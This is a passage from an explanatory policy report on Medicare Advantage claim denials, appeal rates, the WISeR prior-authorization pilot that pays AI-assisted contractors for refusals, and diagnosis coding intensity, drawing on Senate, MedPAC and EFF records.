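In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay. At those prices and the rates in the table above, a wrongful denial saves the insurer about $13,300, $20,800 and $37,400 respectively, before handling costs. Because so few patients appeal, an insurer that reversed every skilled nursing denial as soon as the patient appealed would still avoid paying 82 percent of the cost of the denied stays.

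Patients probably appeal and win wrongful denials more often than other denials, but these estimates assume they don't. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials and insurers overturned just over 80 percent of those, so about 6 percent of all denials were reversed. The Inspector General's sample from that year suggests that 13 percent were wrong. If every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, appeals fixed nearly half of them, and insurers kept only about 54 percent of the money they saved by wrongly denying claims. If wrongful denials were no more likely than others to be reversed, insurers kept 94 percent. The true figure is probably in between.

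The savings may also be smaller because the plan often pays for other care instead, such as a nurse's visits at home. They may be larger because some patients who win their appeals have already gone home and never use the stay, and because a refusal may discourage the doctor's next request.

The formula leaves out some costs to the insurer. Members may switch to another plan, regulators may fine the company, and patients may sue. A patient who goes home too early may fall and return to the hospital at the plan's expense. But these costs are uncertain and may come years later, while the money saved appears in this year's accounts. The formula also omits the patient's pain, lost mobility and lost savings, most of which cost the insurer nothing.

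If insurers paid a fine only when they lost an appeal, the fine would have to be large to cancel what they save by denying care. Ignoring handling costs, the break-even fine is *C*(1 − *a* × *o*) ÷ (*a* × *o*), where *C* is the cost of the care, *a* is the share of denials appealed, and *o* is the share of appeals that succeed. For skilled nursing, that is nearly five times the cost of the stay, or about $78,000 per overturned denial.

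None of this proves that an insurer refuses care because it has done this calculation. Even if all its wrongful denials were accidental, it could still have little financial reason to look for them.

### Predicting which patients will appeal

The UnitedHealthcare group that discussed predicting appeals in December 2022 met again in January 2023. Notes from that meeting include a reference to "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

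Part of the discussion was about collecting better information. About 15 percent of naviHealth's requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's main website, which was set up differently from naviHealth's own. An employee said naviHealth's checklist made staff much less likely to have to go back to the provider with questions. Getting complete records at the start helps patients by preventing denials that the doctor would otherwise have to appeal.

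The group also wanted to use past appeals to flag similar new cases and "take action earlier". The January meeting ended with the question of whether machine learning could show what to do during clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal". An insurer can change the outcome by approving care it would otherwise have wrongly denied, which fits the group's stated goal of making the correct decision early. It can also change the outcome by writing denials that are harder to overturn. In 2019 a lead medical director at Humana recommended changing the company's letter templates to improve its ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". Better explanations help patients when a denial is right, but they only make a wrongful denial harder to correct.

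The Subcommittee does not report that UnitedHealthcare built the model. CVS had a related plan in March 2020, when an internal presentation listed predicting the volume of appeals as a "top priority". CVS had already collected the data but never put a model into use.

Whether such a model would help patients depends on which probability the insurer acts on. The chance that an appeal would succeed is evidence about whether the denial was wrong, but the chance that a patient will appeal depends largely on the patient's circumstances. For example, two patients who need a $16,000 nursing stay might each have a 95 percent chance of winning an appeal. One has a daughter who is a lawyer and a 60 percent chance of appealing. The other lives alone and has a 2 percent chance of appealing. By the formula above, wrongly refusing the first patient saves the insurer about $6,900 before handling costs,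 and wrongly refusing the second saves $15,700. A model that maximized savings would therefore deny care more readily to patients who have no one to help them appeal.

Even a well-meant model could make appeal statistics misleading. Suppose that 200 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong, and that patients appeal 100 denials and win 80. The insurer then uses a model to predict the successful appeals and approves those 80 requests from the start. This helps 80 patients, but it also lowers the overturn rate from 80 percent to zero. Regulators who relied on that rate would think the insurer had stopped making mistakes, although 120 of the remaining 920 denials, or 13 percent, would still be wrong.

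To avoid this, an insurer could train its model on a random sample of denials that independent doctors had reviewed, and leave out information that mainly predicts who will complain. It could then recheck every denial that looks doubtful before sending the letter. The method would be working if errors fell among the denials that nobody appeals.

### Appeals written with AI

Patients and doctors can also use AI, for example to draft an appeal letter or find the coverage rule that supports a request. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, presents AI as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that also use it. In its marketplace analysis, KFF also expects AI tools to help with appeals, but warns that they may be difficult to oversee.

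There is little public evidence so far on whether AI-written appeals succeed more often, or whether the people using them would have appealed anyway. National figures don't show a surge in appeals. Patients appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024. The figures that insurers published for 2025 don't include the number of appeals, so they can't show whether the share has risen since.

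A large increase in appeals would reduce how much the insurer saves by denying care. If patients appealed 36 percent of skilled nursing denials instead of 18 percent and kept winning 95 percent of the time, the share of the cost that the insurer keeps would fall from 83 to 66 percent. The additional appeals might be weaker, and if they succeeded only half as often, the insurer would keep 74 percent. In either case, refusing care would still save money, but the insurer would have twice as many appeals to process.

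Patients face other obstacles besides writing the appeal letter. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Only one in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. A chatbot can explain these rights to someone who asks, but it can't supply a missing medical record, and it may cite a study that does not exist. A patient recovering from surgery may also need someone else to notice the denial and start the appeal.

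AI could also make appeals a better measure of error. If contesting a denial became so easy that most patients did it, the patients who appealed would better represent all those who were denied. The overturn rate would then be closer to the true share of wrongful denials, provided that insurers still decided each appeal on its merits.

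## Paying contractors a share of the spending they prevent: Medicare's WISeR test

People in traditional Medicare mostly avoided these disputes because their doctors rarely had to ask permission before treating them. That changed for some treatments in six states in January 2026, when CMS, which runs Medicare, began a test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to help review doctors' requests, and CMS pays them a share of the money their refusals are supposed to save. EviCore has similar contracts with some private insurers, but CMS has published its formula, so anyone can estimate how much a contractor earns from a refusal.

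### How a request is reviewed

The test runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). Each state has one contractor to review requests, including Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio and Virtix Health in Washington.

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, lists the 13 services that need approval in Washington State. They include steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, bone cement for collapsed vertebrae, neck fusion surgery and several kinds of implanted nerve stimulator. Medicare already had written coverage rules for all of them, and CMS says WISeR does not change those rules.

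A doctor can send the contractor a request before treating the patient. The contractor should usually answer within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient. Its software can help assess the request, but a clinician must confirm any finding that the care fails Medicare's criteria. The doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request. Medicare then holds the bill while the contractor asks for the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to send.

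After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. To file a formal appeal, however, she must first perform the procedure and bill for it, knowing that Medicare will deny the claim. Presumably few doctors will take that risk with an expensive implant, so resubmission is the main way to correct a wrongful refusal.

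### What a refusal earns

Let *B* be the average amount Medicare pays when a patient in that area receives the service, excluding the patient's share. Let *d* be the fraction of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. CMS subtracts this fraction because Medicare was already saving that money. Let *m* be a quality multiplier based on measures such as accuracy and speed. For each refusal that qualifies, the contractor receives

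*B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *m*.

The multiplier is 100 percent for contractors that earn at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for those that earn 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for those that earn less. If the treatment has already taken place, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on the actual bill instead of the average.

A refusal doesn't count toward a contractor's payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins, or if an appeal leads Medicare to pay the claim. CMS therefore waits at least 120 days after each quarter before making a final payment. It may advance half of the expected payment, and it takes back money if a later appeal succeeds.

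Suppose the average payment for a service is $1,000, Medicare used to deny 5 percent of claims for it, and the contractor has a top quality score. The contractor then earns $237.50 for each refusal that stands. CMS doesn't publish the contractors' costs, so suppose also that an approval by software costs $5 and each review by a clinician costs $40.

| Decision | Payment | Cost of review | Contractor's gain or loss |
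|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | $0 | $5 | −$5.00 |
| Correct refusal that stands | $237.50 | $40 | +$197.50 |
| Wrongful refusal that nobody contests | $237.50 | $40 | +$197.50 |
| Wrongful refusal reversed on resubmission | $0 | $80 | −$80.00 |

The formula pays the same for a correct refusal as for a wrongful one that the doctor doesn't contest. In this example, a wrongful refusal pays the contractor more on average than an approval unless doctors get at least 73 percent of wrongful refusals reversed. A contractor that received only justified requests and approved them all would lose money on every one.

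The amount CMS treats as saved is also an estimate. A patient who is refused a back injection may get physical therapy or surgery instead, at Medicare's expense, without changing the contractor's payment. A private insurer keeps all the money it saves by refusing care, while a WISeR contractor gets at most a quarter. But the insurer also has to pay for further treatment if the patient gets worse, which the contractor does not.

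### Which safeguards change the sum

In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS answers critics of this arrangement by pointing to clinician review, audits, quality scores, unlimited resubmissions and the recovery of payments after successful appeals. It also says that a contractor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and must cover the cost of every additional review. CMS argues that this rewards contractors for getting the first decision right.

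That argument works best when doctors persist. If the second review involves a conversation with a specialist and costs $150 instead of $40, the break-even point in the example falls from 73 to 52 percent. But for an implant with an average payment of $20,000, a refusal earns the contractor $4,750 and the break-even point is 96 percent. The cost of another review does little to discourage refusals of the most expensive services.

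The 120-day limit weakens it further, because if a doctor waits longer and then wins, the contractor can still be paid for the original refusal. The guide also treats the later request as new for payment purposes, so a second refusal could apparently earn a second payment. That seems to conflict with CMS's promise of one payment per patient.

Because a clinician must review refusals, they take more work than automatic approvals, which favors the patient. But the clinician works for a company that earns money only from refusals, so the doubts about Cigna's medical directors apply here too.

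The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent to wrongful refusals. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 refusals that qualify for payment and adds 100 wrongful ones that nobody contests. If the errors move it from the top quality band to the middle one, it loses 5 percent of its payments but still earns 4.5 percent more than before. If they move it to the lowest band, it earns 1 percent less than before. CMS has stronger penalties, since it can withhold payment altogether or remove a contractor from the program. An audit that includes uncontested refusals could trigger those penalties.

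Since July 2026, contractors have also had to exempt reliable doctors from review. A doctor qualifies by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period, with at least 90 percent approved. Contractors may lower the 90 percent threshold but not raise it. In the example, the contractor earns $1,120 from a doctor with 92 approvals and 8 refusals that stand, and it loses that income by exempting her. The contractor's own decisions also determine who qualifies. At the 90 percent threshold, a second refusal disqualifies a doctor with ten requests.

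### Refusals in the first three months

A status report dated March 30, 2026 shows that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the test's first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. The companies that process Medicare's claims sent such reports to CMS. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained them through a public-records lawsuit and released about 1,000 pages in September.

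EFF's summary of those figures doesn't separate missing paperwork from medical refusals. Under CMS's rules, the contractor should dismiss a request that lacks essential information, such as a valid Medicare number, without judging whether the patient needs the care, and it earns nothing for the dismissal. But it may refuse a request that contains technical errors or too little documentation, and it can earn the full payment for that refusal if the request includes a few basic details. Its pay can therefore depend on how it classifies a faulty request.

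CMS clarified the rules on dismissals when it revised its guide on February 27, so contractors may have counted them inconsistently before then. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* tells doctors that a dismissal is not a denial and that technology alone never declines a request. Virtix's high refusal rate could reflect poor paperwork from doctors new to the process, unnecessary treatments, or bad decisions. Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Virtix on March 17 about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

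In Texas, the contractor approved 62 percent of requests initially and 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit, as summarized by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The second figure probably includes resubmissions, since a clinician should already have checked medical refusals before the contractor issued them. If so, doctors got about 58 percent of the initial refusals reversed. In Medicare Advantage, where correcting a denial usually takes an appeal, patients and doctors get only about 9 percent reversed. Resubmission seems to correct a far larger share of refusals than appeals do, though many of the Texas reversals may have happened because doctors later supplied missing documents.

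EFF's complaint compares the Texas figures with a 92 percent approval rate in Medicare Advantage. That comparison is harsh because private plans require approval for many routine services that they nearly always allow, while CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. Traditional Medicare's older approval programs are a closer comparison, and their refusal rate was 22.9 percent in 2024. The Texas refusal rate started well above that and later fell to 16 percent.

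### Delays and missing decisions

Many early problems involved unfinished software and delays, and had little to do with whether AI judged patients correctly. About a month before launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready, because CMS had refused to postpone the start. Yet in March, Ohio doctors complained of long waits. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request, while patients' surgeries were canceled.

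*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced more than 800 further pages of records, which EFF published in October. The records include CMS's letters to four of the six contractors. As Hanson reports, CMS told Genzeon in February that 459 New Jersey cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. CMS found that Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal, and threatened to withhold payment. EFF had earlier identified Virtix as the contractor that had to submit such a plan.

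Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, blamed its compressed start and said the technical problems did not affect its clinical reviews. The released letters don't include replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS was checking on its contractors, but the public learned this only because EFF sued.

The University of Washington's hospitals reported that responses took an average of 15 to 20 days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete took four to eight weeks. The hospitals earn money from these procedures, and the senator who published the survey opposes WISeR, so both had reason to stress the problems. But the delays are credible because CMS's letters and the status reports support them, including one request in the reports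 that went unanswered for 83 days.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mail carrier in Washington, was denied a steroid injection on March 4. It was approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after the original request. While he waited, back pain kept him from driving, and he canceled an anniversary cruise. He walked again after the injection. If the approval came through a resubmission, Virtix earned nothing from his case, but it also faced no financial penalty for the weeks he spent in pain.

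Requiring approval can burden patients even when it is granted. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, drove two and a half hours to a clinic for his regular injection and learned there that he needed approval. He had to make the trip again to get the injection. His case would count as an approval in a table of denial rates.

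### Medicare's case for the test

CMS justifies the test in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), citing estimates that waste makes up about 25 percent of US health spending and that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Some of these services expose patients to risks with little prospect of benefit. Members of private Medicare plans receive about 9 percent fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare, which CMS attributes partly to prior authorization.

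Medicare's earlier programs offer more direct evidence. After CMS required approval for several outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, spending on them fell by nearly a third. It was $51 million in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023. A separate program for routine ambulance rides also reduced spending, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

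These results support requiring approval for a narrow set of overused services, but they don't show that contractors should earn more by refusing. Medicare pays its regular claims processors for the cost of their reviews, according to a Government Accountability Office decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that when Medicare previously paid auditors a contingency fee, a share of the money at stake, the audits led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. Medicare recovers payments from WISeR contractors after successful appeals, which makes a careless refusal less profitable, but only if the doctor contests it.

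Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett produced the best evidence so far on WISeR's effects by comparing the six test states with the rest of the country. Patients in the test states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected in the first half of 2026 and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of services outside the program did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), which makes a general decline in medical care an unlikely explanation.

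Levin-Scherz adds that the data include patients outside Medicare, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. If half of the injections went to people WISeR doesn't cover, and their care did not change, a 15 percent fall overall would mean a 30 percent fall among those it does cover. The decline was largest in the first three months and then shrank. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or patients whose injections were delayed in the winter may have received them in the spring.

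Neprash says the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't separate care that was refused from care that doctors never requested. The difference affects the contractors' pay, because they earn nothing when a doctor stops ordering an unnecessary injection. CMS requires them to teach doctors which treatments Medicare covers, but doing this well leaves them fewer refusals to charge for.

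### Congress and the courts

In December 2025, before the test began, House members introduced the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act to stop it. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the notice took effect. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO disagreed, partly because the notice moves the real decision on these claims from Medicare's regular processors to the new contractors.

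Senator Ron Wyden then proposed a resolution to repeal WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking it up. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would ban federal funding for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the program running. The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could include the ban. In June, Democrats also asked CMS for more data about the test (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

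EFF's lawsuit, filed in March, seeks records and doesn't ask a court to end the program. CMS is still producing documents. One planning paper from June 2025 discusses adding more urgent services in later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and drugs without public coverage criteria. A delay of several weeks would be much more dangerous for patients who need these services than for most people waiting for a back injection.

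### What WISeR could reveal

Researchers can study WISeR in ways they can't study private insurers. Its coverage rules and payment formula are public, and public-records law covers its contracts and internal reports. Medicare also has claims data for patients inside and outside the test states, so it can follow patients who were refused a service for years and check whether they later received it, needed surgery or went to the emergency room.

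The test can't easily show whether AI or the payment formula causes a change, because every state received both at once. A state where contractors used the same software for a flat fee would have been a much better comparison. Because CMS pays the same 25 percent share of the spending prevented for every service, refusing an expensive implant earns a contractor much more than refusing an injection. If independent doctors found that contractors wrongly refused expensive services more often, even after accounting for how difficult the cases were, that would suggest the payments influenced decisions. If Innovaccer approved everything in Ohio for long enough, a fall in treatments there could show how much the paperwork alone deters doctors.

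These studies would require CMS to publish figures for each contractor and service. The most useful figures would separate first requests from resubmissions, and medical refusals from dismissals and missing documents. They would also show the time from the first request to the final decision, the payments to the contractor, and how often clinicians overruled the software. CMS already requires contractors to report many of the basic numbers, so publishing those would cost little.

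The most important missing figure is the share of uncontested refusals that were wrong. CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of them and some approvals, without telling the doctors what the contractor had decided. It could then publish the error rates for both refusals and approvals.

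## Diagnosis codes that raise payments to Medicare Advantage insurers

Besides keeping more money by refusing care, a Medicare Advantage insurer can raise the monthly payment it gets from Medicare by recording more diagnoses. This doesn't involve denying anyone care, and members may even gain, because some of the extra money pays for extra benefits. Taxpayers bear most of the cost, but people in traditional Medicare also contribute through higher premiums. MedPAC estimates that excess payments to Medicare Advantage plans, from all causes, add about $175 a year to each Medicare enrollee's premium for doctors' services.

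### How a diagnosis raises the payment

In simplified form, Medicare pays a plan for each member

payment = base rate × risk score.

The risk score is a sum of weights. One weight reflects the member's age and sex, and each recorded condition that the model counts adds another. An average person in traditional Medicare scores 1.0. At a base rate of $1,000 a month, a condition with a weight of 0.3 adds $300 a month, or $3,600 a year.

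MedPAC gives actual payment amounts for 2022, under an older version of the model. An insurer received $6,726 a year for an 80-year-old man without Medicaid, before any diagnoses. Diabetes without complications added $1,284 and vascular (blood vessel) disease added $3,620, for a total of $11,630. The 20 most common conditions added an average of about $3,400 each.

Extra diagnosis codes also help a plan compete by bringing in more money for member benefits. In a hypothetical example from MedPAC, three plans cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. A plan with 3.5 stars for quality and ordinary coding gets $15 a month per member for extra benefits. A five-star plan with the same coding gets $49. A 3.5-star plan that records enough diagnoses to raise its average risk score from 0.97 to 1.03 gets $52.

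### Why true diagnoses can cause overpayment

Coding intensity is how sick the recorded codes make patients look, whether or not the codes are justified. Upcoding means billing a code that the patient's condition or care does not support. Medicare can overpay even if nobody upcodes, because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little financial reason to record every diagnosis.

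Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare cost $8,000 a year each, and 200 of them have an illness that costs another $3,000. Their doctors record the illness in only 100 cases. The recorded patients cost $11,000 each. The other 900 cost $8,333 on average, because 100 of them also have the illness. CMS would set the basic payment at $8,333 and add $2,667 for the diagnosis. These payments add up to the correct total of $8.6 million as long as doctors record only half of the cases.

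If a private plan enrolls 1,000 identical people and records all 200 cases, Medicare overpays it by about $267,000, or 3.1 percent. This happens even though all the codes are true, because the plan codes differently from the doctors whose records CMS used to set the prices. Complete records could also help the plan treat its members.

### How insurers find diagnoses

Insurers often start looking for missing diagnosis codes in data they already have. An insulin prescription suggests diabetes, so a program can flag any member who takes insulin but has no diabetes code. The insurer then needs a record from a medical visit that supports the diagnosis.

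One way to find that support is a chart review, in which coders read medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not submit. Another is a health risk assessment, a set of questions and checks during a yearly wellness visit or a home visit. MedPAC counted the conditions each method identified in 2022 and the payments they produced in 2023.

| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
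| Members with at least one condition identified | 12.0 million | 7.7 million |
| Conditions identified | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Conditions with no other supporting record that year | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Medicare payments for those conditions | $24 billion | $15 billion |

These figures imply that each condition in the third row earned a plan about $2,600 or $2,700. Together the two methods accounted for about $34 billion, or about half the effect of coding intensity in 2023. This total is less than the sum of the two amounts, presumably because some conditions appeared in both. Wellness visits and similar examinations produced about 80 percent of the assessment money, which leaves roughly $3 billion for home visits, even though home visits get much of the public criticism.

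A diagnosis that no other record supports may be wrong, in which case Medicare paid for an illness the member didn't have. If it is right, the member may have gone a year without treatment for it. The lack of other records may also have an innocent explanation, such as a plan failing to submit the record of a visit or a doctor listing more diagnoses than the form could hold.

In a 2025 letter to UnitedHealth, Sen. Chuck Grassley's office cited an October 2024 report by the health department's Inspector General, which found that UnitedHealth had gained the most from diagnoses that appeared only in home assessments or chart reviews. The Becker's article *Senate finds UnitedHealth used ‘aggressive strategies’ in Medicare Advantage* cites an estimate that UnitedHealth received $8.7 billion for such diagnoses in 2021. The company objects to that estimate.

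Insurers also ask doctors to confirm suspected diagnoses. Some plans send a form listing the conditions and pay the doctor for completing it, or for each code submitted. An insurer that owns the practice has more influence. MedPAC describes one company that reportedly uses a dashboard to compare how many chronic conditions its physician groups identify and offers bonuses as an incentive.

A working paper by Meyers and colleagues, which MedPAC cites, followed patients whose primary care doctors joined corporate practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. Patients who had become that much sicker should have used more care or different medicines, but the researchers found no corresponding rise in their use of care or in risk scores based on prescriptions. Better record-keeping could explain part of the increase, but probably not all of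 it.

### Searching in only one direction

A chart review can reveal a diagnosis that the doctor forgot to submit, which earns the insurer money. It can also reveal that a submitted diagnosis has no support in the chart, in which case the insurer owes money back.

Suppose coders review 1,000 members' charts and find 80 missing conditions and 80 unsupported ones, each worth $3,400. If the insurer corrects both kinds of error, the total payment it receives does not change. If it only adds the missing conditions, it gains $272,000, even though every diagnosis it adds is real.

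The federal government accused Aetna, CVS's insurance business, of keeping Medicare Advantage payments for diagnosis codes that its own chart review didn't support. According to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Aetna paid coders to identify every condition that members' charts supported for payment year 2015, then submitted the additional codes they found. It allegedly did not withdraw codes it had already submitted when the coders' work failed to support them.

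The same settlement covered codes for morbid obesity from 2018 to 2023. Aetna allegedly submitted or failed to withdraw the diagnosis for members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with it. A simple program can catch this error by comparing the diagnosis code with the body mass index in the same record. Aetna settled without a finding of liability.

### What is known about the use of AI

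The best-documented use of AI is choosing which charts people should read. MedPAC reports that some plans and vendors appear to use AI to find charts that are likely to raise revenue. It cites 2020 documents from Blue Health Intelligence and UnitedHealth's Optum.

Such a program can make a search one-sided even if every coder is honest. If a review costs $30 and a new condition is worth $3,400, reviewing a chart is profitable whenever the chance of finding one exceeds about 0.9 percent. Finding an unsupported condition would lose the insurer the same $3,400. A program that ranks charts by expected revenue will therefore put those most likely to contain unsupported codes near the bottom, and the coders may never see them.

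Senate investigators described the workforce UnitedHealth uses to capture diagnoses as "augmented by artificial intelligence", according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee had asked the company whether it used AI to find diagnoses and whether people confirmed them.

Many insurers probably also use software to read the charts, since current language models are good at finding diagnoses in doctors' notes. But this is a presumption, and much of the alleged misconduct didn't require AI. The Justice Department describes Aetna's reviewers as paid coders and doesn't attribute any false code to software.

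### UnitedHealth's instructions to doctors

In January 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee's majority staff published a report based on more than 50,000 pages of UnitedHealth documents that Sen. Chuck Grassley, the committee's Republican chair, had requested. *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System*, from Grassley's office, gives several examples of how the company taught doctors to diagnose conditions.

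UnitedHealth told doctors to diagnose "physical dependence" in patients taking opioids as prescribed if they would have withdrawal symptoms after suddenly stopping, even if they had never had any. Many people who take opioids for a long time become dependent in this sense without being addicted. But the diagnosis let UnitedHealth use codes that also cover moderate and severe opioid use disorder, and Medicare paid UnitedHealth at the rate for those codes.

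The guidance for dementia generally required only two of four signs: an abnormal result on a short cognitive test, disorientation, memory problems and loss of independence. The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screening test. CMS stopped paying extra for dementia in 2014, partly because of concerns about upcoding, and resumed in 2020. Researchers found that new dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5 percent relative to traditional Medicare. Some of the increase may be real cases that doctors had previously missed, but the timing suggests that payment affected how hard plans looked for dementia.

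Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth also told doctors to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients taking certain drugs, without checking why another doctor had prescribed them. Insulin is strong evidence of diabetes because it has few other uses, but a heart drug may treat several conditions, so inferring a diagnosis from the prescription produces more false diagnoses.

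According to Grassley's office, UnitedHealth's software could fill in a diagnosis of alcohol dependence by default. If the doctor did not correct an incorrect diagnosis, the patient could keep the label permanently, because the company told doctors to record past dependence as "alcohol dependence, in remission".

UnitedHealth sent nurse practitioners to members' homes through a program called HouseCalls, where they tested for narrowed leg arteries with a device called QuantaFlo. According to Becker's, a company lawyer told the committee that UnitedHealth stopped using the device after Medicare changed its rules. If the test was worthwhile for patients, a change in payment should not have made it less so. The company may have found a better test, but its lawyer linked the decision to Medicare's rules.

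Fierce Healthcare's *Senate report dings UnitedHealth's MA risk adjustment policies* notes that UnitedHealth also sells its coding insights to other insurers, so its methods can spread through the market. UnitedHealth disputes the Senate report's description of its coding, saying that its programs comply with Medicare's requirements and that government audits have shown this. The Senate staff examined instructions and software documents, so their report is much better evidence of what UnitedHealth encouraged than of how many patients received a wrong diagnosis.

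### How much Medicare overpays

MedPAC projects that risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10 percent higher in 2026 than the same members would have had in traditional Medicare. CMS reduces the plans' scores by 5.9 percent, the minimum the law requires. The scores remain about 4 percent too high, which accounts for about $22 billion of the $76 billion in excess payments to the plans. In 2023, coding added $38 billion to payments.

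MedPAC reaches the 10 percent figure by comparing people with the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and status as living in an institution or not. It assumes such groups are equally sick on average, so it attributes any remaining difference in their risk scores to coding. If people who choose private plans are sicker in some way these characteristics miss, the method overstates the effect of coding. MedPAC says adding more characteristics made little difference.

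Laboratory tests provide an independent check on diagnosis codes, because a plan can't change the results by coding more thoroughly. A study by Oseran and colleagues, which MedPAC cites, used laboratory data and medical records and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among Medicare Advantage members than in traditional Medicare. A different study, however, found that plans reported obesity 96 percent more often and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. Diabetes really was more common in the private plans, so the two groups aren't equally healthy in every respect, but the other results suggest that much of the gap comes from coding.

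Rebecca Buck of the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for the private plans, argues that the true figure is much lower. She cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at 1.5 to 2 percent (Buck 2026, in *MedPAC*). If that is the amount left after CMS's 5.9 percent cut to the plans' scores, it is about half of MedPAC's estimate and would imply excess payments of roughly $9 billion to $12 billion a year. If it is the amount before the cut, CMS is cutting the scores too much. Government experts disagree enough that the $22 billion estimate should be treated as uncertain.

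MedPAC has also lowered its estimate of coding intensity for 2025, from the 16 percent it projected that year to 12 percent. Michael Chernew and Paul Masi, who led MedPAC, acknowledged in a response published by the USC Schaeffer Center that these estimates are "analytically challenging" and that researchers should compare different methods. Insurers also object that the estimates ignore the value of the benefits they provide, as in an industry statement quoted in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*. Those benefits may be a reason to spend the money, but they don't change how much Medicare spends.

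Coding intensity also varies widely among insurers. In 2024, the ten largest ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to 20 percent above it. Because CMS cuts every insurer's scores by the same percentage, an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare loses 5.9 percent, while one that codes 20 percent higher still comes out about 13 percent ahead. An insurer has to code about 6 percent higher than traditional Medicare to break even, so the cut penalizes those that don't. Insurers accuse hospitals of upcoding too, and the American Hospital Association complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) that insurers want "a sicker enrollee population" for risk scores and a healthier one when bills arrive.

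### Lawsuits and settlements

The federal government combats upcoding mainly through the False Claims Act, which penalizes people and companies that knowingly submit false claims to it. The law also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

In 2011, Benjamin Poehling, a former finance director at UnitedHealth, brought the largest of the cases described here. He alleged that the company searched charts for codes to add but ignored evidence of codes it should delete. The Justice Department took over the case in 2017, and it involved about $2 billion in alleged overpayments, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*.

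In March 2025, Suzanne Segal, a court-appointed special master, recommended judgment for UnitedHealth. Her *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found that the government had no evidence on two essential elements of its case, one of which was that the codes were invalid. The Star Tribune's *Whistleblower case against UnitedHealth shouldn’t proceed* quotes her finding of a "complete failure of any evidence" that the medical records did not support the codes. UnitedHealth called the case wasteful and said Segal had found no evidence that it was overpaid or did anything wrong.

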